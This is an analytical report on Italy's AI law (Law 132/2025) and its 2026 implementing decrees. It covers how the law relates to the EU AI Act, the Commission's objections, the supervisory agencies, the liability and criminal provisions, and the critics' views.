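# How Italy's AI law (Law 132/2025) was received and how it compares with other EU countries' laws

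## What does Law 132/2025 do, and what had the EU left for Italy to decide?

Law 132/2025 is Italy's law on artificial intelligence. Parliament gave it final approval on 17 September 2025, and it has been in force since 10 October 2025. Many commentators describe it as the first comprehensive national AI law in the European Union. Its 28 articles deal with AI in hospitals, workplaces, professional practices, public offices and courts. They also name the agencies that supervise AI in Italy, amend copyright and criminal law, and leave much of the detail to the government. The government supplied most of that detail in 2026 through two legislative decrees, which the cabinet adopts within limits set by parliament and which have the force of law. Decree 160/2026 covers civil and criminal liability and police use of AI, and Decree 179/2026 covers supervisory authorities, penalties and training.

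The EU already had an AI law when Italy passed Law 132/2025, and most of the rules that an AI company in Italy must follow come from that EU law. How much Italy could still decide depends on how the EU law divides responsibilities between the EU and its member states.

### What the AI Act settles and what it leaves open

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies directly in every member state. An EU directive, by contrast, sets a result, and each national parliament "transposes" it by passing its own law to achieve that result. Companies and public bodies have to follow the AI Act as written, and a national parliament cannot relax the Act's duties or, as a rule, add to them.

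Those duties grow with the risk, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). A high-risk system is one used for a purpose that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or medical devices. Its makers and users have strict duties to document the system, manage its risks and keep it under human oversight. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Makers of these models have separate duties, and the European Commission supervises them, rather than any national authority.

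The AI Act's rules take effect in stages. *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026), a guide for small businesses, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, and 2027 for the high-risk duties. The EU had amended the Act shortly before that August date, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (Casalini and Stringhi, 2026, *Osservatorio 2 2026*).

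Each member state has three jobs under the Act. It must name at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems in use or on sale and can order corrections or impose fines. It must set penalties within the Act's ceilings and a procedure for imposing them. It must also provide a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under official supervision.

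Countries also keep their powers over matters that the Act does not regulate, most clearly criminal law, but also civil procedure, the running of courts and hospitals, and public investment. The Act lets them give workers more protection than it provides.

The Italian government treated its own bill and the AI Act as parts of one framework from the start. The *Analisi del quadro normativo in materia di Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a briefing from the Dipartimento per il programma di Governo in the prime minister's office, covers both. For Decree 179/2026, *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, published on the legal news site Studio Cataldi, attributes the substantive rules to the AI Act and the institutions, inspections and penalties to the Italian decree. Law 132/2025 does what the Act required of Italy, but it also sets rules for doctors, lawyers, employers and judges that the EU had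 not asked for.

### Principles, and the clause against new obligations

The first six articles of the official text, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), set out principles. Under Article 1(2), courts and officials must interpret the whole law in line with the AI Act. Article 2 borrows the Act's definitions. Oddly, the word "models" on its own means only general-purpose models, because the drafters used the Act's definition of that narrower term.

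Article 3 lists values for the development and use of AI, including fundamental rights, transparency, proportionality, security, non-discrimination and human oversight. Under Article 3(4), the use of AI must not undermine the democratic conduct of institutional and political life, or the freedom of democratic debate from unlawful interference by anyone. The Chamber of Deputies added the clause on interference in debate, according to the bill's rapporteur, Senator Rosa, who was speaking in the Senate (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). Article 3(4) carries no penalty and names no one to enforce it. Article 6 exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces and some police and cybersecurity work from Law 132/2025 when they act for national security or defence, but they must still respect Article 3(4).

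Two other principles have more practical effect. Under Article 4(4), children under 14 need a parent's consent to access AI technologies; from 14 to 17 they can consent to the processing of their data themselves, provided the information they receive is easy to find and understand. Article 5 encourages public buyers to favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres. The official wording is that they *may* do so, although Cleary Gottlieb describes this as a preference they "shall" give. According to Rosa, the Chamber deleted a stricter provision from the bill, which would have required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy.

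Article 3(5) matters most for the law's relationship with the EU. It provides that the law "non produce nuovi obblighi" (produces no new obligations) beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models.

Under Article 3(5), the law's principles can repeat duties in the AI Act but cannot add to them. This limit covers general-purpose models and every AI system, whether high-risk or not. Articles 3(2), 3(3) and 3(6) list many things that developers "must" ensure, from data quality to cybersecurity over a model's whole life cycle, but Article 3(5) stops any of these from going further than the Act. The principles therefore add almost nothing for the maker of a large language model.

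It is less clear whether the law adds obligations for people who use AI. Lawyers must inform clients about the AI tools they use, a duty that the AI Act does not contain. The text can be read to mean either that this duty regulates the legal profession and so is not an obligation "for AI systems", or that it contradicts the clause. The clause also states an effect ("produces no") rather than a prohibition, and it sets no consequence for a provision that does add obligations. Its most likely use is to guide judges, when an article allows two readings, toward the one that adds nothing to the AI Act.

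The clause refers to "the present law", so it is somewhat unclear whether it also covers the decrees. Parliament repeated the limit in Article 16, on the training of AI systems, but not in Article 24, the much broader grant of power behind both decrees. Article 24 does, however, require the government to follow Italy's general criteria for implementing EU acts.

### Health, work, the professions and the state

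Articles 7 to 10 deal with health. AI may support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but the decision always stays with the doctor, and hospitals may not use AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds. Article 7(3) gives patients a right to know that AI is in use. It does not give them a right to learn about the diagnostic benefits or the system's decision logic, although Cleary Gottlieb says it does.

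Article 8 changed more in practice. It lets public bodies, non-profits, research hospitals and companies in joint projects with them reuse health data for AI research without asking patients for new consent, if they remove direct identifiers. They can inform patients through a general notice on a website. They must notify the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority, and can begin after thirty days unless it blocks them. An earlier version also required ethics committee approval, but the Chamber removed that requirement. Article 9 gave the health minister 120 days to issue simplified rules for research data, and Article 10 set up a national AI platform to give doctors non-binding suggestions.

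The provisions on work are less substantial. Under Article 11, AI in the workplace must be safe, reliable and transparent, respect human dignity and not lead to discrimination. The one concrete duty is to tell workers about the use of AI, and it refers back to a 1997 decree that already governed what employers must disclose. Article 12 created an observatory at the labour ministry, with unpaid members, to monitor AI's effects on jobs. (Cleary Gottlieb places work and the professions in Articles 12 and 13, but the main rules are in Articles 11 and 13.)

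Article 13 allows members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and accountants, to use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must prevail in the service they provide. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. The article sets no risk threshold, so it applies to an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot, just as Article 7 applies to a clinic with a diagnostic system.

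Article 14 lets public offices use AI to support their decisions, but a human official remains solely responsible for the outcome, and people affected must be able to learn how the system works and trace its use. Under Article 15, only judges may decide how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, ordinary courts also need the justice ministry's authorisation to try out or use AI. Article 17 assigns civil disputes about how an AI system functions to the *tribunale*, the ordinary court of first instance, rather than to lay justices of the peace.

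### Authorities, money, copyright and crime

Article 20 does the first of the jobs the AI Act gave Italy by naming the national authorities. AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, is the notifying authority. ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, is the market surveillance authority and Italy's point of contact with the EU. The two agencies run the sandbox together. Existing financial supervisors keep the market surveillance role for banks, securities markets and insurers. Critics objected from the outset to the choice of two government agencies. Article 19 adds a national AI strategy, which ministers must approve at least every two years.

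Article 23 authorises investment of up to €1 billion, the figure in most headlines, in shares and similar stakes in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. These can be small innovative firms or potential "national technology champions". The money comes from a venture capital fund that Italy set up under a 2018 law. Article 27 rules out any new costs to the public budget from the law, except €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI experiments at the foreign ministry. Ministries, courts and the two supervisory agencies must carry out their new tasks with their existing staff and funds.

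On copyright, Article 25 inserts the word "human" into the definition of a protected work. A work made with AI still qualifies if it results from the author's own intellectual effort. The article also applies the existing exceptions for text and data mining (automatically copying material to analyse it) to AI models. As Cleary Gottlieb explains, research organisations and cultural institutions may mine material for scientific purposes, and anyone else may mine it unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 26 makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison, and raises the penalties for several older offences when the offender uses AI.

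### What took effect at once

Much of the law applied from 10 October 2025 without further measures. Other parts state aims that are not enforceable by themselves, and still others had little effect until a minister or the cabinet acted.

| Effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Binding by themselves | Parental consent (4(4)); doctors' decisions and patients' right to know (7); health research data (8); professionals (13); public offices and courts (14, 15, 17); choice of authorities (20); copyright (25); crimes (26) |
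| Statements of principle | Aims and values, including democratic debate (1, 3); media pluralism (4(1)); economic development (5); most of the article on work (11) |
| Waiting for a decree or other act | Rules for the security services (6(3)); simplified health data rules (9); health platform (10); make-up of the work observatory (12); training of AI systems (16); supervisory powers, fines, education, police use and liability (24) |

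The rows overlap. ACN became Italy's market surveillance authority as soon as the law took effect, but it still needed a decree under Article 24 for the detailed powers to demand information, inspect without notice and fine companies under the AI Act. Article 13 binds every lawyer in the country but has no penalty of its own.

### From the bill to the decrees

Parliament gave the government twelve months for the decrees, and the whole process took about two and a half years:

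- **April 2024:** the cabinet approved the bill, which ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 78* (2024), a summary by the builders' association, describes as a set of principles for the whole life cycle of AI. It reached the Senate on 20 May, a few weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act.
- **March to June 2025:** the Senate passed a first version on 20 March, and the Chamber passed an amended one on 25 June.
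- **17 September 2025:** the Senate gave final approval.
- **10 October 2025:** Law 132/2025 entered into force.
- **4 August 2026:** the cabinet gave final approval to both decrees.
- **30 September 2026:** Decree 160/2026 entered into force. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) counts 22 articles in it, on police use, crimes and compensation for damage.
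- **23 October 2026:** Decree 179/2026 entered into force, with changes to doctors' continuing education among its contents, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026).

Decree 179/2026 backed the soft language on work with some firm rules. ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026) reports that employers may not hire, change a contract or dismiss on the basis of automated processing alone, and that a dismissal that breaks this rule is void. However, the cabinet narrowed the rule before final approval, so that searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final hiring decision, even when it eliminates an applicant. This exception may matter as much as the rule, because employers have the most reason to automate that stage.

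The government seems not to have used its delegated power under Article 16 to write general rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods that developers use to train AI, with remedies and penalties for breaches. Garante Privacy (2026), in its opinion of 29 July, lists the powers behind each of the two draft decrees. Together, the drafts draw on every item in Article 24(2), but neither list includes Article 16. The twelve-month deadline for using that power was 10 October 2026, subject to a sixty-day extension if the government sent parliament a draft late. Decree 179/2026 does extend trade-secret protection to components of algorithmic training, according to Studio Cataldi.

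## Does the law duplicate EU rules or split the single market?

National law can overlap with an EU regulation by repeating it or by adding to it, and EU law restricts both. Since its *Variola* judgment of 1973, the Court of Justice has held that a member state may not restate a regulation's provisions as national law, because doing so hides their EU origin. Adding stricter duties, which lawyers call gold-plating, is unlawful where the regulation leaves no room for them. It also means that a company that already complies in France has to do more to comply in Italy. The European Commission objected to the Italian bill on both grounds ten months before it became law.

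### The Commission's ten objections

Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, governments must send the Commission their draft "technical rules", including rules for online services, and wait at least three months before adopting them. If the Commission thinks a draft conflicts with EU law, it can reply with a "detailed opinion". The opinion is not binding as a judgment is, but a government that ignores it risks infringement proceedings. Italy notified the Commission of its draft on 2 August 2024, according to *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025). The Commission sent detailed opinion C(2024) 7814 in early November.

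Commentators disagree about how much of the bill the Commission's opinion covered. Burelli, in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (2025), and Agrati, both of the University of Milan, say it covered only the provisions Italy had notified as technical rules, which were a preference for Italian data centres and labelling duties for AI-made content. The Senate's EU-policies committee listed ten points in a summary printed in *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The longer list is more convincing because the law firm Hogan Lovells describes largely the same points in *AI Legislation*, and because the Senate later rewrote several passages outside those provisions in much the way that, according to the committee, the Commission had asked.

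| The bill as notified | The Commission's objection | Result in Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General reference to EU law (Art. 1) | Should name the AI Act | Changed as asked |
| Its own definition of "AI models" (Art. 2) | Differs from the AI Act; should refer to the Act's definitions | Changed as asked |
| Preference for suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy (Art. 5) | Unclear; should cover only national security interests | Softened: "strategic" data, and buyers "may" prefer such suppliers |
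| Patients' right to learn the benefits and decision logic of AI (Art. 7) | Should cover only the fact that AI is in use | Changed as asked |
| Professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks (Art. 12, now 13) | No restrictions on systems that are not high-risk | Reworded, but the restriction largely remains |
| Courts may use AI only for organising work and legal research (Art. 14, now 15) | Should follow the AI Act's test of significant risk | Replaced by a rule that reserves decisions to judges |
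| AgID and ACN as authorities (Art. 18, now 20) | Authorities need the independence of data protection bodies | Kept |
| Power to write rules on unlawful uses of AI (Art. 22, now 24) | The AI Act already has provisions on penalties | Kept |
| Visible "IA" label or audio notice on AI-made broadcasts (Art. 23) | Overlaps with the AI Act's transparency duties and exceeds them | Dropped |
| Duties for video-sharing platforms (Art. 23) | Unclear how this avoids overlap with the same duties | Dropped |

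Agrati concluded in July 2025 that parliament had broadly accepted the objections. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, written after the Senate's first vote, says the Senate had resolved only the problem of definitions. The table is closer to Agrati's view, at least on the number of changes. But the two points parliament left unchanged have since become especially contentious: the choice of two government agencies as supervisors, and the power the government later used to create a new AI crime.

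The compromise on data centres is also weak. Agrati argues that the word "may" still encourages officials to prefer a supplier because its servers are in Italy, which is hard to reconcile with free movement inside the EU. Burelli points to amendments that would have easily fixed this by extending the preference to data centres in any member state, but the final law still refers only to Italian territory.

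Agrati also worries that Article 2 could lead people to think the AI Act applies only where Italian law has no rule of its own, because the article refers to the Act for whatever the Italian law does not expressly provide. This seems too pessimistic, because in the bill that returned to the Senate the reference covers only definitions.

Her more practical point is that the officials who apply the rules first will tend to use the Italian text because it is closer to hand. Unlike judges, they cannot ask the Court of Justice which rule is right. The AI Act prevails over a conflicting Italian statute, as parliament's research services noted in their June 2025 dossier on the bill, but a company may have to go to court to have that confirmed.

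In July 2025, the Senate's EU-policies committee reviewed the Chamber's amendments and saw no problem under EU law. But Agrati, writing that same month, thought infringement proceedings were possible.

### Too much Italian law, or too little?

Two academic critics of the finished law came to nearly opposite conclusions. Matteo Paolanti's *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) praises Article 3(4), the principle that AI must not undermine democratic institutions or free debate. It argues that the AI Act concentrates on individual rights and the market, while Article 3(4) protects democracy as a collective good. But Paolanti fears "harmonized fragmentation", in which every country has the same regulation but fills the gaps with its own agencies, sector rules and industrial policy, until the law differs in substance. If every government favours its own "national champions",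 Europe could end up with 27 separate AI ecosystems, with different standards and duplicated infrastructure.

Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026) argues in *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act* that Italy held back too much. In her view, the no-new-obligations clause makes the AI Act's requirements a maximum as well as a minimum, which gives up room to protect people better in health care, employment and public administration. For example, she argues that the Act leaves environmental rules for AI open, but Italy has barred itself from making them. Spain's stricter draft contains no such clause. Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* traces the Italian clause to the Commission's scrutiny, which makes it look more like a concession to Brussels than a free choice.

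Much of this dispute depends on whether countries may go beyond the AI Act's rules. Bokszczanin-Gołaś mostly treats the Act as a minimum that countries may exceed, although she allows that it sets a maximum for high-risk systems. The Hogan Lovells lawyers treat the whole Act as a maximum. Burelli places it between the two, since the EU's choice of a regulation suggests full harmonisation but many provisions leave governments a good deal of freedom.

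The AI Act's first recital favours the stricter reading, under which member states may restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems only if the Act explicitly authorises them to. Italy therefore had less legislative freedom to give up than Bokszczanin-Gołaś suggests. It can also take that freedom back, because the clause is in an ordinary law and parliament can depart from it in a later one.

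Employment is the clearest exception, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act expressly lets countries give workers stronger protection. The duty to tell workers about AI is therefore a good test of whether the Italian clause contradicts the rest of the law. Bokszczanin-Gołaś interprets the duty broadly, so that it covers any AI system that affects working conditions and requires employers to consult unions first. This would seriously burden small firms.

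The text of Article 11, quoted in the trade newsletter Sistema Ratio, is narrower. It only refers back to Article 1-bis of the 1997 decree, which has covered automated systems since 2022 and, since 2023, only fully automated ones. Article 1-bis requires employers to inform union representatives but not to consult them. The duty is therefore not new, and it is compatible with the clause against new obligations. Even a new duty to workers would have been lawful under the AI Act, though it would have contradicted that clause. Some of Bokszczanin-Gołaś's article numbers also differ from the official text. For instance, she places the clause in Article 3(6), when it is Article 3(5).

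Paolanti's fear is better founded for the rules on how people use AI. EU product rules let a manufacturer sell the same certified diagnostic system in every member state, but a clinic in Italy must leave the decision to a doctor. Bokszczanin-Gołaś gives the example of screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where some AI tools have outperformed human experts in published studies. These tools would be most useful where there are no eye specialists, but a strict reading of the Italian rule could limit their use there.

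Article 3(4) probably achieves less than the praise for it suggests, because it has no enforcer and the no-new-obligations clause limits it. The Verfassungsblog essay itself warns that the provision could become either empty symbolism or a tool of discretionary government control. Empty symbolism looks like the more likely outcome as the provision stands.

### Compensation for harm

In 2026 the argument moved to Decree 160/2026 and its rules on compensation and crime.

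The AI Act has no rules on compensation, which Bokszczanin-Gołaś counts among its most significant gaps. Someone harmed by an AI system has to sue under other rules. In an ordinary claim based on fault, they have to prove that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused them harm. The causal link is often the hardest part to prove. If a clinic ignores the instructions for a diagnostic system and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis, the patient can show the error and perhaps the breach, but not what happened inside the system, and the clinic or the supplier holds the logs.

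To address this, the decree introduces a presumed causal link. This shifts the burden of proof to the clinic, which must show that something else led to the error. The presumption does not make the clinic liable for every wrong diagnosis.

This does not duplicate the AI Act, but it can make the same accident more expensive in one country than in another. The EU is partly responsible, because in 2025 the Commission dropped its proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have given all member states a common presumption of causation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which countries must transpose by 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume causation in some cases, but it applies to defective products, not to careless users such as the clinic.

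### A crime of missing safeguards

The criminal part of the decree has alarmed the technology industry more. According to *Sull'AI l'Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech* (Michelin, 2026), Article 12 of the decree adds Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. Its placement suggests a link to Article 437, which already punishes employers who leave out safety devices meant to prevent accidents at work.

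The new crime covers failing to adopt technical safety measures or adequate human oversight for a high-risk AI system, when that failure endangers life or public or individual safety, even if no one is injured. Italian criminal law requires intent unless a provision states otherwise, and the decree extends liability to gross negligence in certain circumstances. The article also covers people who unlawfully alter an AI system.

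The bill allowed the government to create a crime covering the production, circulation and professional use of any AI system, as the justice committee's opinion in Senato della Repubblica shows. The government limited the crime to high-risk systems, which brought it closer to the AI Act's categories. This also suggests an answer to the Commission's objection about penalties. The Act requires member states to set penalties for breaches, so Italy can argue that Article 437-bis sets a heavier penalty for breaching safeguards that EU law already requires, without adding new safeguards.

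That argument works only once the EU duties for high-risk systems apply, which they do not yet. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first-reading position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the final regulation postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2027. Article 437-bis, which makes it a crime to neglect high-risk systems, has been in force since 30 September 2026. The Italian crime therefore exists for some months before the main EU rules on how to look after those systems apply.

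Until 2027, what the crime covers depends on how Article 437-bis is read. If it presupposes a duty found elsewhere, it could cover only safeguards that other laws already require, for example on workplace safety, medical devices or machinery. If it creates the duty itself, companies would face prosecution in 2026 for lacking something that the EU has told them they may put off, and courts would have to decide what "adequate" oversight means without the AI Act's detailed requirements to guide them.

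The first reading is easier to defend, because people must be able to know in advance what a criminal law requires of them, and because Italian courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can. A prosecutor could still argue that a dangerous system is just as dangerous before the EU deadline as after it. A hospital that removed human review from an emergency triage system would be unwise to rely on the postponement, and would probably breach its ordinary duties to patients anyway.

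Agrati warned in 2025 that Italy was legislating before the EU had finished implementing its AI Act, and that the Italian rules might be out of date from the start. On this point, the Italian and EU rules are at least temporarily mismatched.

### Industry's complaints and the government's case

Michelin's article appeared in the magazine Formiche on 5 August 2026, the day after the cabinet approved the decree. It reports three main complaints:

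- Companies expected one EU rulebook and must now deal with a second, Italian layer, which makes compliance more expensive and the law less predictable.
- Managers fear personal prosecution. One source complains that criminal law is "everywhere" in Italy, and another mentions the recent final conviction of a former head of the state railways over the Viareggio disaster, a case that had nothing to do with AI.
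- Italy has a reputation for intervening early, which dates from the Garante's temporary suspension of ChatGPT in 2023.

The sources are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how many companies share these views or whether any has changed its investment plans. The complaint about a second layer of rules has some merit. The fear of prosecution seems too broad, because most commercial AI, such as credit scoring or marketing software, does not endanger anyone's life or safety. The crime matters most to makers and users of AI in fields like medicine, transport and heavy machinery.

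Signed criticism is easier to find for the earlier bill. Six Hogan Lovells lawyers wrote that Italy's easiest way to avoid overlap was to withdraw it. The Senate's EU-policies committee found the bill compatible with EU law but took up some business concerns. It asked for a narrower duty to inform employees, to avoid needless compliance costs, and for industry to have a role in the new labour observatory (Senato della Repubblica).

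The government argued from the beginning, in its technical analysis, that the bill did not overlap with the AI Act but accompanied it in areas that belong to domestic law. The Senate's constitutional affairs committee repeated this argument. It is a good defence of having a criminal provision at all, since criminal law is mostly national, but it does not clarify what Article 437-bis requires of companies before 2027. Burelli argued that even without its conflicts with EU law, the bill would be largely superfluous, and that its purpose seemed mainly political. Awkwardly for the government, Michelin notes that the cabinet approved the liability rules at the same meeting where it adopted measures to attract data centres and other digital infrastructure.

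### Deepfakes and satire

Law 132/2025 itself created the deepfake crime, Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code. It applies to anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that have been falsified or altered with AI and could be mistaken for genuine. The AI Act requires labels on deepfakes but leaves criminal punishment to member states, so there is little duplication.

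Bokszczanin-Gołaś objects that the crime covers anything "capable of misleading", has no exception for satire and could deter legitimate political humour. She leaves out the requirements of harm and lack of consent, which narrow the crime considerably, and an obvious parody deceives nobody. Her objection still has some force, because a realistic imitation of a minister can lose its context once people share it online, and satirists do not ask for consent. Prosecution normally requires a complaint from the victim, but one exception covers public authorities attacked because of their functions, and satire often targets them.

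### A CV-screening system in Milan

Suppose an employer in Milan receives 800 applications for a job. It buys software that ranks them and rejects the lowest 600 before anyone reads them. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so EU and Italian rules both apply.

| Question | EU rules | Italian additions |
|---|---|---|
| How must the employer supervise the software? | From 2027: follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs | General principles of safety, transparency and non-discrimination (Law 132/2025, Art. 11) |
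| Whom must it tell? | From 2027: workers' representatives, affected workers and applicants | Already: workers and union representatives, under the 1997 decree, if the system is fully automated |
| Can the software reject people alone? | Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects | Decree 179/2026 bars hiring by automated processing alone, but exempts search and selection |
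| What if an applicant suffers harm? | No compensation rules in the AI Act; other EU law, such as data protection law, may apply | Presumed causal link in civil claims (Decree 160/2026) |
| Could managers face prosecution? | The AI Act provides for fines | Only if missing safeguards endanger life or safety (Art. 437-bis) |

The employer should not rely on the exemption in Decree 179/2026 to reject the 600 automatically, even though it appears to allow this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to automated decisions like these, and an Italian decree cannot take that right away. The safest course is to have a person with real authority review the rejections.

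If the software marks down career breaks and so rejects more women than men, a rejected applicant might use the presumption in Decree 160/2026. The presumption may add little, though, because EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Article 437-bis is very unlikely to matter, since a bad ranking does not put anyone in physical danger.

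If the same company uses the software in Lyon, it will have the same AI Act duties there from 2027. The extra work in Milan is mainly giving the notice required by the 1997 decree, which predates Law 132/2025, and checking that a person makes the final hiring decision.

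## What did critics find weak or missing, from independent supervision to frontier models?

If the CV-screening software in Milan broke the AI Act, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) would investigate. Both ACN and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) answer to the prime minister. Critics repeatedly objected to this choice of agencies, from the first bill in 2024 to the hearings on the decrees in July 2026. They said much less about the most capable AI models, over which Italy has little authority.

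### Who supervises what

Decree 179/2026 confirms the two agencies in the roles Law 132/2025 gave them, leaves the financial regulators in charge of their own sector and gives the Garante a limited role. Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), the draft the government sent to parliament, explains this division in detail, and Studio Cataldi reports the same one in the final decree.

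| Body | What it supervises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | The organisations that certify AI systems | A firm that wants to certify biometric software |
| ACN | AI systems in general | CV-screening software |
| Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS | High-risk systems that banks, investment firms and insurers use in their financial services | Credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance |
| Garante | High-risk systems for policing, borders, justice and democratic processes | Facial recognition by police |

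ACN has the widest powers. It can inspect without notice, remotely or on site, and can act on a complaint, after a serious incident or on its own initiative. If a product such as an industrial machine contains AI, ACN inspects it jointly with the authority already responsible for that product. If the two disagree about which of them has jurisdiction, the enterprise ministry calls a meeting to settle it.

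A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants and screen job applicants would deal with three authorities: Banca d'Italia for the loans, ACN for the hiring, and the Garante for personal data in both. CONSOB, the securities regulator, seems to have nothing to supervise for now, because the AI Act lists only two kinds of high-risk financial system, and the government's report assigns one to Banca d'Italia and the other to IVASS, the insurance regulator.

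### How independent must a supervisor be?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not say they must be separate from the government. EU data protection law is stricter, requiring bodies like the Garante to act with "complete independence". The AI Act applies that stricter standard only in Article 74(8), which covers high-risk systems for policing, migration, justice and democratic processes.

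The decree gives exactly that area to the Garante, which partly answers the Commission's 2024 objection that Italy's authorities needed the independence of data protection bodies. In other areas, EU law probably allows a government agency to be the supervisor, as long as it acts impartially in practice.

The two agencies will find it hardest to show they are impartial when a ministry is using the AI system. Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, told the Chamber of Deputies on 21 July 2026 that the agencies would have to check public offices and the executive, on which their own composition depends. She called this a dangerous "short circuit" between the controllers and the controlled (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421*). She would have preferred a single autonomous agency that consulted the other regulators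 but made its decisions alone.

Her point about ministries is strong, but she overstates what EU law requires. The AI Act does not require a single agency, and it lets countries decide whether one body handles both notification and market surveillance. AgID and ACN also overlap less than Numerico suggests, because AgID checks the certifiers and ACN checks the systems. Disputes between ACN and the sector regulators seem more likely.

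CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, had made a similar complaint a year earlier. Its *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025) called the agencies an extension of the prime minister's office and objected that they would also help develop the AI industry. Article 20 does give AgID the task of promoting AI as well as supervising the bodies that certify AI systems. CGIL also worried about ACN's links to the intelligence services and about what might happen to data collected in workplaces.

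The Garante originally wanted the job for itself. In March 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to parliament and the government that it already had the expertise and independence to apply the AI Act. By 2026 its demands were more modest. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), adopted on 14 July and publicised on 29 July, was a favourable opinion with four conditions:

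- The Garante should be able to issue guidelines in its area, as the other authorities can in theirs.
- Its own procedure should govern the fines it imposes, including the rules on where the money goes.
- The decree should settle whether the state is directly responsible when the Garante assesses a system's conformity. This matters because the AI Act makes the Garante the certifier, as well as the supervisor, of some biometric systems for the police.
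- The Garante should take part in sandbox projects that use personal data, as Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires.

The government defended the structure mainly by citing expertise and coordination. Its report on the draft says that the financial regulators have specific know-how, and that the decree leaves existing sector rules alone while giving all the authorities one common framework. Another, more practical argument for AgID and ACN is that they already exist. The AI Act's deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025, and a new independent body would have taken even longer.

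Italy was slow in any case. CGIL warned in May 2025 that the agencies' functions would not be clear until a decree was issued, although the AI Act's first prohibitions had applied since that February. In July 2026 the government, by then in a hurry, sent parliament the draft decree before it had opinions from the Garante, AgID or ACN. The decree entered into force almost eighteen months after CGIL's warning.

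### New tasks on the old budget

Independence will not help a supervisor much if it cannot afford engineers. Article 70 of the AI Act also requires countries to give their authorities enough money, infrastructure and staff, including experts in AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Article 51 of the draft decree required public bodies to carry out their duties with existing staff and funds.

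*Bozza D.lgs. IA autorità formazione lavoro Relazione tecnica* (2026), the government's financial report on an earlier draft, already provided for AgID to take on its new functions at no extra cost to the public budget. Numerico said that trying to run sandboxes, training and protection against harmful AI at almost no cost guaranteed failure. She feared that unpaid sandbox work would attract mostly companies with something to gain, and wanted unions, consumer groups and patients' associations to take part.

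Garante Privacy's complaint carries more weight because it comes from one of the supervisors. The Garante said that its current funding was insufficient for its many tasks, including the new ones under the AI Act, and that the no-spending clause would have to be accompanied by a general review of its budget.

Zazoom's *Il decreto sull'intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026) reports that the published decree includes €100 million for teacher training. This fits the government's priorities, since Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), the press release on both drafts, put training first and called it the condition for the whole national AI strategy. The money does not pay for inspectors at ACN. Whether Italy meets Article 70's requirements on resources will depend on how many specialists the agencies can move from other work, and cybersecurity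 staff are hard to spare.

### What the unions wanted

CGIL opposed both the choice of agencies and the breadth of the government's delegated powers. It thought parliament should have settled more of the substance itself, after a debate with unions, universities and independent authorities. The union's argument is stronger for the rules on work and crime, where most of the choices were political, than for technical EU rules, where delegation is normal in Italy.

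The union CGIL asked for employers to reach an agreement with unions before introducing AI. It complained that Article 11 of the law did not expressly mention informing or negotiating with workers' representatives. Employers already had to inform union representatives, so the omission matters mainly for negotiation.

An older law also gives unions some leverage. Article 4 of the 1970 Workers' Statute generally requires employers to get a union agreement or the labour inspectorate's permission before installing equipment that can monitor workers remotely. An AI system that tracks warehouse staff may therefore already need such approval. One that only ranks job applicants probably does not, so the gap is widest in recruitment.

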